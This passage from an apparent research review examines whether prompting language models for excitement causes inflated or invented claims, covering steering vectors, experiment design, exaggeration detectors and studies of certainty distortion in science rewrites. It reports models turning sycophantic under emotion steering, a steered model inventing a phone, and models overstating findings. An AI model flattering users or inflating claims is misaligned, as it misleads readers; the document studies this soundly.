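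Dropping hedges would be harmless if the model dropped only the unnecessary ones. In the same study, nine models from 2023 answered multiple-choice questions, most of them with a request to state how certain they were. Answers that expressed certainty were correct only 53% of the time, compared with 32% for hedged answers and 25% for guessing. The models' wording carried some information about their accuracy, but not enough to trust them to decide which hedges to drop.

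The loss of hedges can explain "makes you fall asleep sooner", but not the survey, because deleting words can't produce "nine in ten". It should also distort weak findings more, since they need more hedges. One way to measure how much exaggeration it causes is to put the source's hedges back into the exciting text and score it again. Any exaggeration that remains must have another cause. If exciting texts kept as many hedges as plain texts of the same length and still contained more exaggeration, lost hedges would explain very little of the difference.

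### Linked directions inside the model

The last possible explanation is that the direction for excitement in the model's activations partly overlaps with a direction for false or flattering statements. Pushing the model along one would then also push it along the other.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced one way to find such directions, called *persona vectors*. *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers write five pairs of system prompts, with one prompt in each pair encouraging a trait and the other suppressing it. The model answers 20 questions under each prompt. The researchers average the activations over the words of each answer, then subtract the average for the suppressed trait from the average for the encouraged one to get the vector *v*. To steer the model, they change its activations *h* at each word to *h* + α*v*,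 where α sets the strength of the change and a negative α reduces the trait.

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic used a related method to find emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write stories about characters with each of 171 emotions, 12 on each of 100 topics. They averaged the activations for each emotion, subtracted the mean across emotions, and removed patterns that also varied in emotionally neutral text. The vectors represent concepts of emotions, and the researchers don't claim that the model feels anything.

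Some of these vectors make hedges less likely. The "inspired" vector does this to "presumably", and the "loving" vector to "presumably", "supposedly" and "allegedly", although "allegedly" expresses distrust more than scientific caution. The "happy" vector makes words such as "excited" and "exciting" more likely, but the five words it suppresses most include no hedges. The team calculated these effects from the vectors and did not count hedges in finished answers.

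Adding the "happy", "loving" or "calm" vector made Claude's answers more sycophantic, and subtracting any of them made the answers less sycophantic but harsher. In one example, a user believed that their paintings predicted the future. Without an added vector, Claude explained that people notice coincidences and suggested a test. With the "loving" vector, it called the paintings "a profound gift". Since "calm" also increased sycophancy, high energy can't be the cause. Pleasantness seems more likely, so this result is more relevant to warmth than to excitement.

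In *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing whether excitement makes a model say false things. They steered Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, towards joy or anger and asked it questions that contained a false assumption. Steering towards either emotion made the model less likely to correct the assumption. One question assumed that Apple had developed the first smartphone. The unsteered model answered that the first was the IBM Simon of 1994. The model steered towards joy began "I'm so excited to share this with you" and credited the "Motorola DynaMichie", a phone that never existed.

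The excited model made up a detail in that answer, but this is only one example, and the angry model also made up a founder of Google. Banayeeanzade and colleagues warn that the models used as judges often misread emotional answers and marked some correct ones as wrong, so part of the measured loss in accuracy may be a scoring error. Since joy and anger both reduced accuracy, strong emotion in general may matter more than excitement, or the steering itself may have disturbed the model.

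Research on creativity provides stronger evidence that two directions can overlap. *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs* (Glazer, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) compared two small models' activations when writing unconventional and straightforward stories, and when giving wrong and right answers to trivia questions. The directions for creativity and wrong answers had a cosine similarity of 0.74 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.69 in Llama 3.1 8B, on a scale where 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated and −1 means opposite. Pushing the models towards creativity lowered their trivia scores, and pushing them away from it raised the scores.

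The same study contains evidence against a simple link between upbeat tone and error. For comparison, the team derived a direction for positive sentiment from positive and negative film reviews. Its similarity to the direction for wrong answers was −0.39 in Qwen and −0.13 in Llama, so positive sentiment pointed slightly away from error. A favourable film review need not be excited, but the result suggests that a request for excitement is riskier when the model treats it as a request to be creative than when the model only becomes more positive.

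Izawa and colleagues tested a trait closer to excitement: one of their six personas was "passionate", which they describe as high-energy drive. Steering towards it changed scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by no more than 0.5%. Only the persona for making up information caused a larger drop. This is good evidence that a passionate style doesn't erase a model's knowledge. It is weaker evidence about what the model writes freely, because multiple-choice questions leave no room to make up details. Strong steering also made the model's free text much less coherent, even though MMLU scores held steady. The coherence score, which was given by a model judge, counted made-up content as well as confusion, so some of that decline may have been false claims.

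All these experiments change the activations directly, often more strongly than an ordinary request would. A better test would ask for excitement in words and then block the corresponding direction. If the text became less exciting but the false claims remained, that direction would not be responsible for them. Izawa and colleagues ran a similar test with personas. They used a system prompt to ask for a persona and switched off a few attention heads, which carry information from one word to another. The persona faded but the knowledge scores stayed the same, so style and stored knowledge seem to be at least partly separate.

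### What each explanation predicts

An inferred character or a learned genre may work through a linked direction inside the model, so evidence for one of these explanations need not count against the others. Most of the evidence comes from small or old models. Wu and colleagues reviewed releases up to October 2026 and found few comparable measurements of style and sycophancy for the newest models.

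The table gives the prediction that follows from each explanation taken alone. A weak finding has little evidence behind it, like the result of the app trial without a comparison group.

| Explanation | Weak or strong findings | Base or chat models | Excitement or other tones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned genre | The genre's stock claims appear with both | Both | Each tone brings the claims of its usual genre, so an alarmed tone brings those of scare stories |
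| Inferred character | Errors with both, and on unrelated facts | Both, but less in chat models with a firmly trained careful character | Depends on how reliable such speakers usually are |
| Preference training | Worse for weak findings, which need hedges | Mainly chat models | Any tone in which raters excuse errors; overconfidence in calm answers too |
| Too little to be excited about | Worse for dull findings, whether weak or strong | Mainly chat models, which try to carry out the request | Any tone the source can't support, such as frightening or funny |
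| Losing the hedges | Worse for weak findings | Both | Any punchy tone, including anger; a tentative tone has the opposite effect |
| Linked directions | Little difference | Both, if the link forms in pretraining | Depends on how far the tone's direction overlaps with the one for false statements |

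## How can tone and accuracy be measured separately?

An experimenter needs separate scores for how exciting and how accurate a text is to choose between these explanations, or to find out whether asking for excitement causes errors at all. The two are hard to separate because removing a hedge changes both. Measuring excitement by counting missing hedges, for example, would guarantee the finding that excited texts overstate their sources.

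### One source, several rewrites

In the basic design, an experimenter gives a model the same source several times and changes only the requested tone. The sources could be short research notes like the one about the sleep app. The experimenter first lists each note's findings and caveats. The model then writes a plain version and an exciting version in separate conversations, so that it can't copy one from the other. Because every source appears in both tones, a confusing note affects both versions and can't explain a difference between them. In fine-tuning experiments, the neutral-tone control has the same purpose as the plain version.

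The rest of the prompt should stay the same and resemble real requests. Most users who want an exciting paragraph probably don't add an instruction to keep every fact, so an experiment that includes one is testing an unusually careful request.

An experimenter needs to compare excited writing with other tones, such as formal or gloomy, as well as with a plain version, because any instruction about style might cause errors. In *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, De Lima, Liu and Yang (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B restate 191,817 short factual claims in five styles, with instructions not to add or remove facts. A second small model checked whether each restatement still made the same main assertion. Sensationalist versions failed this check 3.9% of the time. Versions that appealed to general agreement, with phrases like "It is widely acknowledged", failed 19.2%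 of the time. Without the other styles, the 3.9% would have looked like an effect of sensationalism, but a sober style failed about five times as often.

The check was lenient, though. Its instructions allowed extra information in support of the style, as long as the main assertion stayed the same. In one example, the original says that the guitarist Stevie Ray Vaughan was born in Dallas, Texas. The sensationalist version adds "Blasting onto the music scene" and describes the city as "vibrant". Because the birthplace is unchanged, a checker could pass the sentence whatever else the model had added. Sensationalist versions were also the longest, averaging 36.9 tokens against 21.4 for the originals (tokens are the words and word fragments that a model processes). The 3.9% therefore doesn't measure how often the model invented details, and that rate could be much higher.

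It also helps to test several strengths of request, from "slightly livelier" to "as exciting as possible". If errors increase with each step, a quirk in one prompt's wording is probably not the cause. But the increase may not be steady. It wasn't for the image models in *Tone Matters*, where testing only the gentlest and harshest prompts could have missed the peak. With excitement, a very strong request might produce an obvious parody that misleads nobody.

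*Tone Matters* made inventions easy to recognise by removing from every picture the detail it asked about. A clock might have no hands, for example, so any specific answer had to be made up. A text version of this test would ask a model for an exciting paragraph that mentions user satisfaction, based on a note with no information about it. This would show how readily the model invents missing information, but it would overstate how often the model does so when the prompt doesn't ask for that information.

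Finally, the sources should include both weak and strong findings, since weak ones come with more hedges that the model could drop. With only weak findings, the experimenter couldn't tell whether the model exaggerates everything or only the findings that need hedges. To keep the topic constant, the experimenter could write two notes about the same app and the same eight minutes, one reporting the trial without a comparison group and the other reporting a large randomised trial.

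### Checking that the tone changed

A model may barely change its tone when asked, so equal error rates alone don't show that tone has no effect on accuracy. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) checked whether tone had changed, though it studied confidence rather than excitement. It counted the words that express doubt or certainty in hedged, neutral and confident versions of the same explanations. The counts differed as intended, while the lengths differed by only 1.5 tokens on average.

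*Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) made similar counts for 504 machine learning papers, which Claude Opus 5 had rewritten in confident and cautious wording. The originals contained 1.9 boosters (words that stress certainty, such as "clearly") and 1.5 hedges per 1,000 words. The confident versions contained 3.2 boosters and 0.8 hedges, while the cautious versions contained 0.7 boosters and 13.6 hedges, a much larger change from the originals.

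The team meant to leave the scientific content unchanged, but an example from their own introduction shows how difficult this is. In the original sentence, papers written in different styles "also differ" in content and quality. In the confident version they "invariably differ", and in the cautious one they "tend also to differ". The confident version is inflated in scope by the definitions used here, because "invariably" covers every case and one exception would make it false.

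It is better to measure excitement by features that add no factual claims, such as exclamation marks or the emotional adjectives that Rocklage and colleagues scored. It is better still to ask readers who haven't seen the source how excited each text sounds. If they hear no difference between the versions, there is no point in comparing the errors.

### From sentences to claims

Suppose the model writes, "This amazing app makes people fall asleep eight minutes sooner, and nine in ten users recommend it!" Before comparing this with the note, a checker has to break it into claims. *TriQua* (2026) includes rules for this, including one for sentences that mix opinion and fact. In "The innovative Company X released Product Y", the release is a fact to check and "innovative" is praise.

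This rule removes "amazing" from the sentence about the app. The eight-minute figure matches the note. "Makes people fall asleep sooner" is inflation, and the recommendation from nine in ten users is an invention.

Some sentences are hard to treat this way because they are ambiguous. "Bedtime will never be the same" might be puffery or a promise of lasting results. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) criticises existing methods for ignoring ambiguity or assuming that it can always be resolved. Ambiguous promises are probably common in excited prose, so it seems safer to put such sentences in a separate group and report the results with and without them.

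An omitted caveat leaves no claim in the rewrite to check, so the scorer has to list the caveats in the source and look for each one in the rewrite. The sentence above, for example, leaves out the caveat that there was no comparison group. The natural measure of omissions is the share of the source's caveats that the model dropped. Inventions and inflated claims are measured as a share of the claims in the rewrite, so the two percentages can't meaningfully be added together.

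Inflated claims also need their own score, because a general check on meaning may miss them. The annotation rules in *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) treat "consistently outperforms" and "arguably outperforms" as the same fact in a different tone. Annotators following these rules would not count a switch from "arguably" to "consistently" as a change in meaning, though this is the kind of inflation people suspect from models asked to sound exciting. The rules may still be reasonable for checking whether two sentences are about the same result.

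*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) takes a stricter approach. Researchers rewrote consumer complaints about financial companies in other styles and asked two models to list any factual differences. The instructions count "the bank made an error" and "I think the bank may have made an error" as different. They count a difference as material only if it could reasonably lead a careful complaints handler to another decision. A similar rule would work for omissions from research summaries, with a careful doctor or customer in place of the complaints handler.

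### A worked example

In a hypothetical experiment, a model writes one neutral and one excited version of each of 200 sources, with no limit on length.

| | Neutral | Excited |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 2,000 | 2,800 |
| Unsupported claims | 60 | 140 |
| Share unsupported | 3% | 5% |
| Unsupported claims per text | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The excited texts contain 80 more unsupported claims, partly because they are longer. If their error rate had stayed at 3%, the 2,800 claims would have included 84 errors, which is 24 more than in the neutral texts. The other 56 come from the higher rate:

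- From length: (2,800 − 2,000) × 0.03 = 24
- From the higher rate: 2,800 × (0.05 − 0.03) = 56

The division between error rate and length is partly a matter of convention. Of the 56 errors attributed to the higher rate, 16 come from applying the two-point increase to the 800 extra claims, and these could equally be attributed to length. Both the rate and the number of errors per text are therefore worth reporting. The rate shows whether each claim is more likely to be wrong, while the number per text shows how many errors a reader meets, which here rises from an average of 0.3 per paragraph to 0.7.

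The experimenter could instead set the same length for both versions. This removes the effect of length, but exciting phrases then take up space that other content could use, as in OpenAI's two sample answers about job interviews. A caveat might be left out to make room for them. Running the experiment both with and without a length limit would show how much this matters.

### Why to count sources

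Claims from the same text aren't independent, so the result is less precise than the total of 4,800 claims makes it look. If a model wrongly states that a trial was randomised, it may then make four more claims that depend on that mistake. A poorly written note can also cause several errors.

Suppose the 80 extra errors are spread over 80 sources, with one in each. The average difference is 0.4 errors per source, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.33 to 0.47. Now suppose that only 10 sources are affected, with eight extra errors in each. The average is still 0.4, but the interval runs from 0.16 to 0.64, because the result depends on which few sources happened to be in the sample. Both calculations treat the source as the unit. The experimenter takes the difference *d* between the excited and neutral error counts for each source, and then computes

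mean of *d* ± 1.96 × (standard deviation of *d*) / √(number of sources)

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends paired differences like these and gives a correction for questions that come in groups. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correction raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. On another reading test, it raised the standard error by only 10%.

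Several rewrites of one source aren't independent either. If the model writes four excited versions of each note, the experimenter should average their scores before calculating the difference. Averaging reduces the noise from the model's random choice of words, but there are still only 200 sources, and adding another 200 would usually be more informative than adding rewrites.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes further safeguards that would suit an experiment on tone. One is to compare two samples from the same model that should not differ, such as two batches of neutral rewrites. A significant difference in accuracy between them would mean that something was wrong with the scoring or the statistics. Another is to decide beforehand how small a difference counts as no difference. Otherwise, if an experiment with too few sources found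 no significant difference, that result could be mistaken for evidence that excitement is harmless.

### Thirty ways to write an abstract

Qiu, Chen and Li (2025), in *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style*, used a version of this design on a large scale. They took 8,485 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, and had GPT-4o mini extract the methods and results. A model then used this material to write 30 new abstracts for each paper, each in the style of a different persona. One persona was a mid-career academic who stresses limitations after receiving harsh reviews. Others imitated well-known researchers. The prompt required every abstract to be within 15 words of the original's length and asked for a style that was "not too promotional".

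To rank the personas, the team showed GPT-4o two abstracts of the same paper at a time and asked which one overclaimed more. They compared each pair of personas on 20 papers, which made 8,700 comparisons. They then used the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn the results of paired contests into a ranking. It gives each persona a strength π, and the probability that A beats B is

P(A beats B) = π_A / (π_A + π_B)

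If A has strength 3 and B has strength 1, A should win three comparisons in four. Qiu and colleagues estimated the strengths that best fit all the results and used their logarithms as scores. On this scale, a one-point lead means odds of about 2.7 to 1.

The personas' win rates against the papers' original abstracts ranged from 14% for the most cautious to 94% for the most assertive. In a check with 42 people, the majority agreed with GPT-4o on 88.4% of 69 pairs. A persona told to be "enthusiastic and results-driven" had the second-highest score of the 30, which is probably the closest result here to a test of excitement. Two-thirds of the personas scored higher than the original abstracts, even though the prompt warned against promotional writing.

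Because the results were the same for every persona, the differences between abstracts must come from how the model wrote them. The enthusiastic persona may have written livelier sentences, made larger claims, or both. Qiu and colleagues define a stronger style as one that "broadly expands its implications", for example by presenting a method as more widely applicable. That is a broader claim, and it is inflation if the results don't support it. The judge compared abstracts without seeing the results, so it couldn't tell whether a bold claim had good evidence behind it.

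For comparison, the team had a model rate each original abstract for overclaiming on a scale from 1 to 10, this time with access to the methods and results. Most scores were 2 or 3. The scores alone don't show whether most of the abstracts were fairly accurate or the model couldn't make fine distinctions.

Qiu and colleagues also found that scores for the original abstracts rose sharply after 2023, and they attribute most of the rise to writing with language models. They estimate that models wrote 20.9% of the text in the highest-scoring tenth of abstracts from 2024 and 2025, and 9.0% in the lowest-scoring tenth. This suggests that models may raise the scores, especially since most of the study's personas also outscored the human originals, but authors who like bold claims may be quicker to use a model. Papers with higher-scoring abstracts also had more citations, about 24 more for each extra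 point, after allowing for reviewers' ratings, field and year. Because the score mixes tone with claims, we don't know which attracted readers.

This design could measure tone and accuracy separately if one judge chose the livelier abstract and another checked each claim against the results. If the enthusiastic persona's abstracts were judged livelier but made no more unsupported claims than the cautious persona's, then the tone had not made them less accurate.

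### Detecting exaggeration

Comparing thousands of claims with their sources by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to automate the work. In *Semi-Supervised Exaggeration Detection of Health Science Press Releases*, Wright and Augenstein (2021) used press releases that Sumner, Bratton and their colleagues had coded to collect 663 pairs of sentences. Each pair contained the main claim of a paper's abstract and the matching claim from the press release. They converted the coders' ratings to a four-step scale, from no relationship through correlation and possible cause to definite cause. The press release exaggerated, making a stronger claim than the abstract, in 144 pairs. The claims were equally strong in 406 pairs, and the press release's claim was weaker in 113.

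Their best system scored 61 out of 100 on a measure that gives the three groups equal weight and penalises both misses and false alarms. A system that always answered "equal" would have been right for 61% of the pairs but would have scored only about 25. Rating the two sentences separately and comparing the ratings worked better than judging the pair directly. Definite causal claims were the hardest to classify, particularly when the other sentence only suggested a cause. That is a problem here because "might help" to "helps" is the change we would most expect in an exciting rewrite. Current models are far more capable than the one used in 2021, but the scale still covers only cause and certainty, so it would miss a benefit of eight minutes described as an hour.

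In *RIGOURATE*, James, Xiao and colleagues (2026) cover more kinds of overstatement. They collected 10,641 claims from the abstracts and introductions of 872 machine learning papers, and had eight models find the relevant evidence in the rest of each paper. The models then scored each claim from 0 (fully supported) to 1 (clearly overstated), both with and without the reviewers' comments.

When two researchers rated 30 of the claims, their agreement with the models was 0.62, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The team also trained smaller models for the task, and the best reached 0.578 on a different measure of agreement, which also has a maximum of 1. But its target was the average score of the eight models, so any mistake they shared would count as correct. This level of agreement is good enough to compare averages over hundreds of texts, but not to decide whether a single sentence is exaggerated.

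James and colleagues also tested their detector on four versions of a claim about how a language model's sentence representations shift during training, each paired with the same evidence. A version beginning "Our observations suggest" scored 0.1. One that called the movement "consistent" and included an unsupported conclusion scored 0.6. One with the phrase "We formally prove" scored 0.85, because the paper contained experiments but no proof. None of the four sounds excited, so the detector can detect inflated claims even when the prose is calm.

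The reverse test, adding "amazing" or an exclamation mark to fully supported claims, is missing. An experimenter should run it before using such a detector on excited text. If the claims' scores go up, the detector is reacting to tone. The same test would be worthwhile for measures of certainty, such as the one Belem and colleagues apply to popular accounts of science.

### Judges that react to style

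Style affects the scores that model judges give, though not always in the same direction. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* reports an experiment on 96 image descriptions written by an older model. The researchers added hedges, an opening phrase such as "Based on the visual information in the image", and a sentence of filler, but no new details about the images. Average scores from three model judges still rose by 0.17 to 0.20 points, and each judge marked slightly fewer answers as containing made-up content.

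The researchers consider this a bias towards style, which is clearly right for the filler but more debatable for the hedges. More than half of the original answers contained invented details, according to the judges, and when a picture shows no dog, "there appears to be a dog" is arguably a smaller mistake than "there is a dog". Because the researchers added the hedges and the filler together, the experiment can't show which raised the scores.

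Macharla Vasu and colleagues found the opposite preference when they asked six models to review the confident and cautious versions of their 504 papers. All six scored the confident version higher more often than the cautious one, by a factor of 1.3 to 7. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have accepted 21% of the papers only in their confident version and 2.8% only in their cautious version.

Most of this seems to be a penalty for hedges. All six models scored the cautious versions below the originals, but only two scored the confident versions significantly above them. Adding hedges to the confident versions lowered the scores from all three models tested, while removing boosters made a significant difference for only one. The reward models in the previous section also penalised hedges. The judges of image descriptions did not, perhaps because they were checking for false statements rather than assessing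 research quality. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) reports that style also affects how model judges rate the same scientific idea.

Wording can affect even a narrow check on facts. Macharla Vasu and colleagues used AlignScore, an automatic measure of factual consistency, to confirm that their rewrites matched the originals. The cautious versions scored 0.895, which rose to 0.935 when the team removed the hedges and boosters. Part of the apparent change in content was therefore a change in expressed certainty. Counting that change is an error only if certainty is not part of the claim, and any study of inflation must treat it as part of the claim.

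None of these experiments used excited text, so they don't show whether a judge would be too lenient or too strict with it. Either bias could ruin the comparison. In the invented example, suppose a judge never flags a supported claim, but finds 90% of the unsupported claims in neutral text and only 70% of those in excited text. It will report 54 errors in the neutral versions and 98 in the excited ones, giving error rates of 2.7% and 3.5%. The measured difference will be less than half the real one.

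One remedy is to hide the tone from the judge. After splitting a text into claims, the experimenter can restate each one plainly, removing praise and exclamation marks but keeping every hedge, and show the judge only the restated claim and the source. Restating can introduce errors, so people should check a sample from each tone. The experimenter can also plant known errors, such as the same false figure in a calm paragraph and an excited one, and see how often the judge finds each. If the judge misses more of them in the excited paragraphs, its other results will understate how much an excited tone harms accuracy.

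## Do models overstate science when they rewrite it for the public?

Researchers have tested language models on jobs that a press office might give them, such as turning a finding into news, summarising a paper or putting an abstract into plain language. None of the researchers asked the models to sound exciting. Asking for news style is different, because it implies a genre and an audience as well as a tone, and a news story can be sober. But the tests do show how much a model changes a claim when the user asks only for a new style or new words.

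In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison. They had five models rewrite the same 397 findings from research papers, once as a plain paraphrase and once as a sentence for *The New York Times*.

### How to tell whether a claim has become more certain

Let *c* be the certainty that a text expresses, from 0 to 1. The change in a rewrite is then

δ = c(rewrite) − c(source)

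Belem and colleagues define *certainty distortion* as the share of rewrites for which δ is not zero. It therefore counts both rewrites that inflate certainty (positive δ) and rewrites that are more cautious than their source (negative δ).

Older programs estimate *c* for one text at a time, and they often miss a strengthened claim if the original already scored high. One gave 0.997 to a sentence in which findings "suggested" something and 0.999 to a version in which they "strongly support" it. Belem and colleagues therefore had a model judge, GPT-5.4 mini, compare the two texts directly, without telling it which was the source. The judge analyzed the wording of each, then chose one of five answers, from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B". It judged every pair once in each order. The team counted a tie if the two answers favored different texts, and used the weaker answer if they differed only in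 strength.

To check the judge, the team asked 129 people to compare 240 of the pairs. People often disagreed, with an agreement score of only 0.25 out of 1. The judge's answers had a correlation of 0.47 with the average human answer, compared with 0.34 for a typical person, so the judge was at least as good a guide to the general view as a single reader.

The team also tested an earlier version of the judge on sentences that models had rewritten to be weaker, stronger or equally certain. It recognised 99 of 100 weakened sentences and 91 of 100 strengthened ones. It also reported a change in 13 of the 100 pairs that were supposed to be equally certain, so some of the distortion in the main results is probably noise.

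### A sentence for *The New York Times*

Both prompts called for one sentence. For the paraphrase, the model was told to avoid copying phrases. For the news version, it was told to imagine being a *New York Times* journalist and make the sentence suitable for publication.

Claude Haiku 4.5 changed the certainty of 48.1% of the findings when it paraphrased them and 74.8% when it wrote them as news. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the share rose from 60.2% to 75.3%. The increase was much smaller for GPT-5.4 nano, from 37.5% to 44.3%. The average for all five models, including Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, rose from 50.6% to 64.3%.

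Almost all of that average increase came from rewrites that sounded more certain than the source. Their share rose from 26.7% to 39.7%, while the share that sounded less certain was about 24% for both requests.

One source sentence about using growth factors to make amputation wounds regrow tissue begins "These studies provide evidence that". GPT-5.4 nano kept "provide evidence", but Claude's news version begins "Scientists have discovered". Another source describes the efficacy of a cancer drug delivery system as "remarkable". Llama called it a "breakthrough", while Claude wrote only that the system "shows promise", so asking for news can also tone a claim down.

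Most of the changes were small. When Belem and colleagues counted only the pairs in which the judge chose "clearly", distortion in the news versions fell to between 4.3% and 15.6%, depending on the model. Four of the five models still strengthened claims more often than they weakened them.

The size of the news effect also depends on the judge. When the team scored the same rewrites with one of the older programs, average distortion rose only from about 30% for paraphrases to 36% for news, and the share with increased certainty rose from 20% to 22%. Such programs are poor at detecting strengthened claims, so these smaller differences don't refute the main result, but they are a reason not to rely on the exact figures.

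Losing hedges explains part of the inflation. Every model except GPT-5.4 nano increased the certainty of 50% to 75% of the most tentatively worded quarter of findings. The same models weakened only 20% to 50% of the most confident quarter. But Claude and Gemini also strengthened about a fifth of the findings that were already confident, for example by changing "show" to "demonstrate", and lost hedges can't explain those changes.

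Brevity explains another part of the overstatement. Shorter rewrites were more likely to sound too certain, which would fit with models cutting words like "may" to save space. Belem and colleagues therefore looked separately at news versions that were within one word of the source's length. Several models still made 45% to 55% of these sound more certain than the source. The studies of press releases lacked this kind of comparison.

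### Larger models

The team gave the news request to larger models from three of the companies. The table's last column is the difference between the first two.

| News rewrites | Certainty changed | More certain | Less certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 44.3% | 23.2% | 21.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 39.5% | 15.1% | 24.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 46.1% | 15.1% | 31.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 49.6% | 25.2% |
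| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.8% | 40.1% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.7% | 31.7% | 24.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 75.3% | 48.6% | 26.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.5% | 49.9% | 19.6% |

The largest Claude model inflated claims much less often than the smallest, but the two weakened claims about equally often. GPT-5.4 weakened claims twice as often as it strengthened them, so asking for news does not inevitably lead to inflation. The larger Gemini model inflated claims as often as the smaller one. The judge belongs to the GPT-5.4 family and might have favoured models from that family, but the older program ranked the GPT models in the same order. The experiments ran between March and May 2026, so they don't cover models released since.

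The models also inflated claims when they were not asked to write news. Belem and colleagues had the five original models paraphrase 500 whole abstracts and summarise each in one sentence, telling them to "preserve the academic tone". The judge found that certainty changed in 15% to 25% of the claims, and increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. The team has not checked this version of the judge against human readers, so these figures are less reliable than those for single sentences.

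### Rewriting a rewrite

Text often goes through several people or chats before it reaches a reader. Belem and colleagues imitated this by having each model repeatedly paraphrase its own output, producing five successive versions. For the research findings, most of the distortion came with the first rewrite, and later ones added little.

They also used 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports. A single rewrite distorted certainty less often than it did for research findings, but increases in certainty built up over repeated rewrites in a way that decreases did not. Claude Haiku 4.5 made 20% of the sentences more certain in one rewrite and 40% in five. One report said there "could be" small amounts of fluid around the lungs. Rewriting changed this to "may be present" and later to "are present".

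The X-ray sentences contained about three times as many hedges per 100 words as the research findings, so the models had more hedges to remove. That might explain the difference, but the two sets of sentences also differ in many other ways.

The team tested two possible causes of distortion in general. One was that a model might strengthen the claims it already accepts and weaken the ones it doubts. The researchers asked the models whether they supported each finding and compared the answers with the changes in certainty. The correlation was about −0.1, so prior belief seems to explain almost none of those changes.

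Chance, the other possible cause, does not appear to explain the distortion. Models normally choose each word with some randomness, which users can adjust through a setting called *temperature*. With the temperature at zero, where the model always picks the most likely next word, distortion was 9% to 20% higher, mainly because more claims became too certain. The stronger wording was therefore the models' most likely choice, as one would expect if they had learnt it from journalism or from preference training. The experiment can't separate those two explanations.

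### Asking the model to keep the certainty

Belem and colleagues then tried a simple remedy, adding three short instructions to the prompts one after another: preserve the meaning of the original, do not hallucinate (make things up), and preserve the original's degree of certainty.

With all three instructions, distortion fell from 64.3% to 41.9% in the news versions and from 50.6% to 40.1% in the paraphrases. News style added less than two percentage points of distortion with the instructions, compared with almost 14 without them. This is encouraging for anyone who wants a livelier style, although the style tested was that of a newspaper.

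The first two instructions made increases and decreases in certainty less common by similar proportions, so the bias towards overstatement remained. Only the third made increases and decreases about equally common, which implies that the share of news versions that sounded too certain fell from about 40% to roughly 20%.

Balanced errors are an improvement for someone who reads hundreds of summaries, but they don't help a patient who reads one overstated sentence. It is also unclear how low the figure could go, because the judge sometimes reports changes that aren't there, and nobody gave human editors the same findings and instructions to see how often their versions would differ from the source.

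### When asking for accuracy made things worse

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, found that a similar instruction backfired. They collected 4,900 summaries of abstracts and articles from ten models, which have all since been replaced by newer ones. They measured inflation in scope, meaning conclusions broader than those in the source, rather than certainty.

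Human coders looked for three signs of a broad conclusion: a claim about a whole category instead of the people studied (as in "parental warmth is protective"), the present tense, or a recommendation to act. One paper reported that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" early heartbeats of a certain kind. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" them, which presents one trial's result as a general fact about coffee.

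Such a change is often harmless, and Peters and Chin-Yee accept that some broad conclusions are justified. They counted any broadening as an error because the user had asked only for a summary.

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion. The table shows how many summaries contained one under each of three prompts, in this order: a simple request, a request that told the model to take a deep breath and work step by step, and an instruction not to "introduce any inaccuracies".

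| Summaries with a broad conclusion, out of 100 | Simple | Step by step | No inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |

Across all the models and abstracts, the instruction to avoid inaccuracies almost doubled the odds of a broad conclusion (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception and improved slightly. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest, but haven't tested, that mentioning inaccuracies may have made them more likely, much as people told not to think of a pink elephant tend to think of one.

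The two studies can both be right. A summary can keep its hedges while broadening its scope, as in "the drug may be effective for children with diabetes", and Peters and Chin-Yee note that many of the broad conclusions did contain hedges. The instructions also differed. One was to "preserve the degree of certainty", which is what the researchers went on to measure. The other was "do not introduce any inaccuracies", without specifying that the present tense would count as an error, so a model could follow it and still write that a treatment "is effective".

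The scoring may also have contributed. Peters and Chin-Yee counted a summary as broad if it contained at least one broad conclusion. If the request for accuracy led to fuller summaries with more conclusions, the count could have risen even if no individual sentence was worse. To settle this, someone would have to try both instructions on the same abstracts with the same models and score the results for certainty and scope.

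The studies also conflict on temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. In the summaries Peters and Chin-Yee collected, the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7, while Belem and colleagues found more distortion at 0. Lowering the temperature is therefore not a dependable remedy. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* relays a more specific suggestion from Peters and Chin-Yee, to ask the model to report findings indirectly and in the past tense, which, like the instruction about certainty, specifies the feature to preserve.

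### Are human writers more careful?

Belem and colleagues used findings that were paired with sentences from real news stories about the same research. The judge found a change in certainty in 23.9% of those news sentences, compared with 44.3% to 75.3% of the models' news versions.

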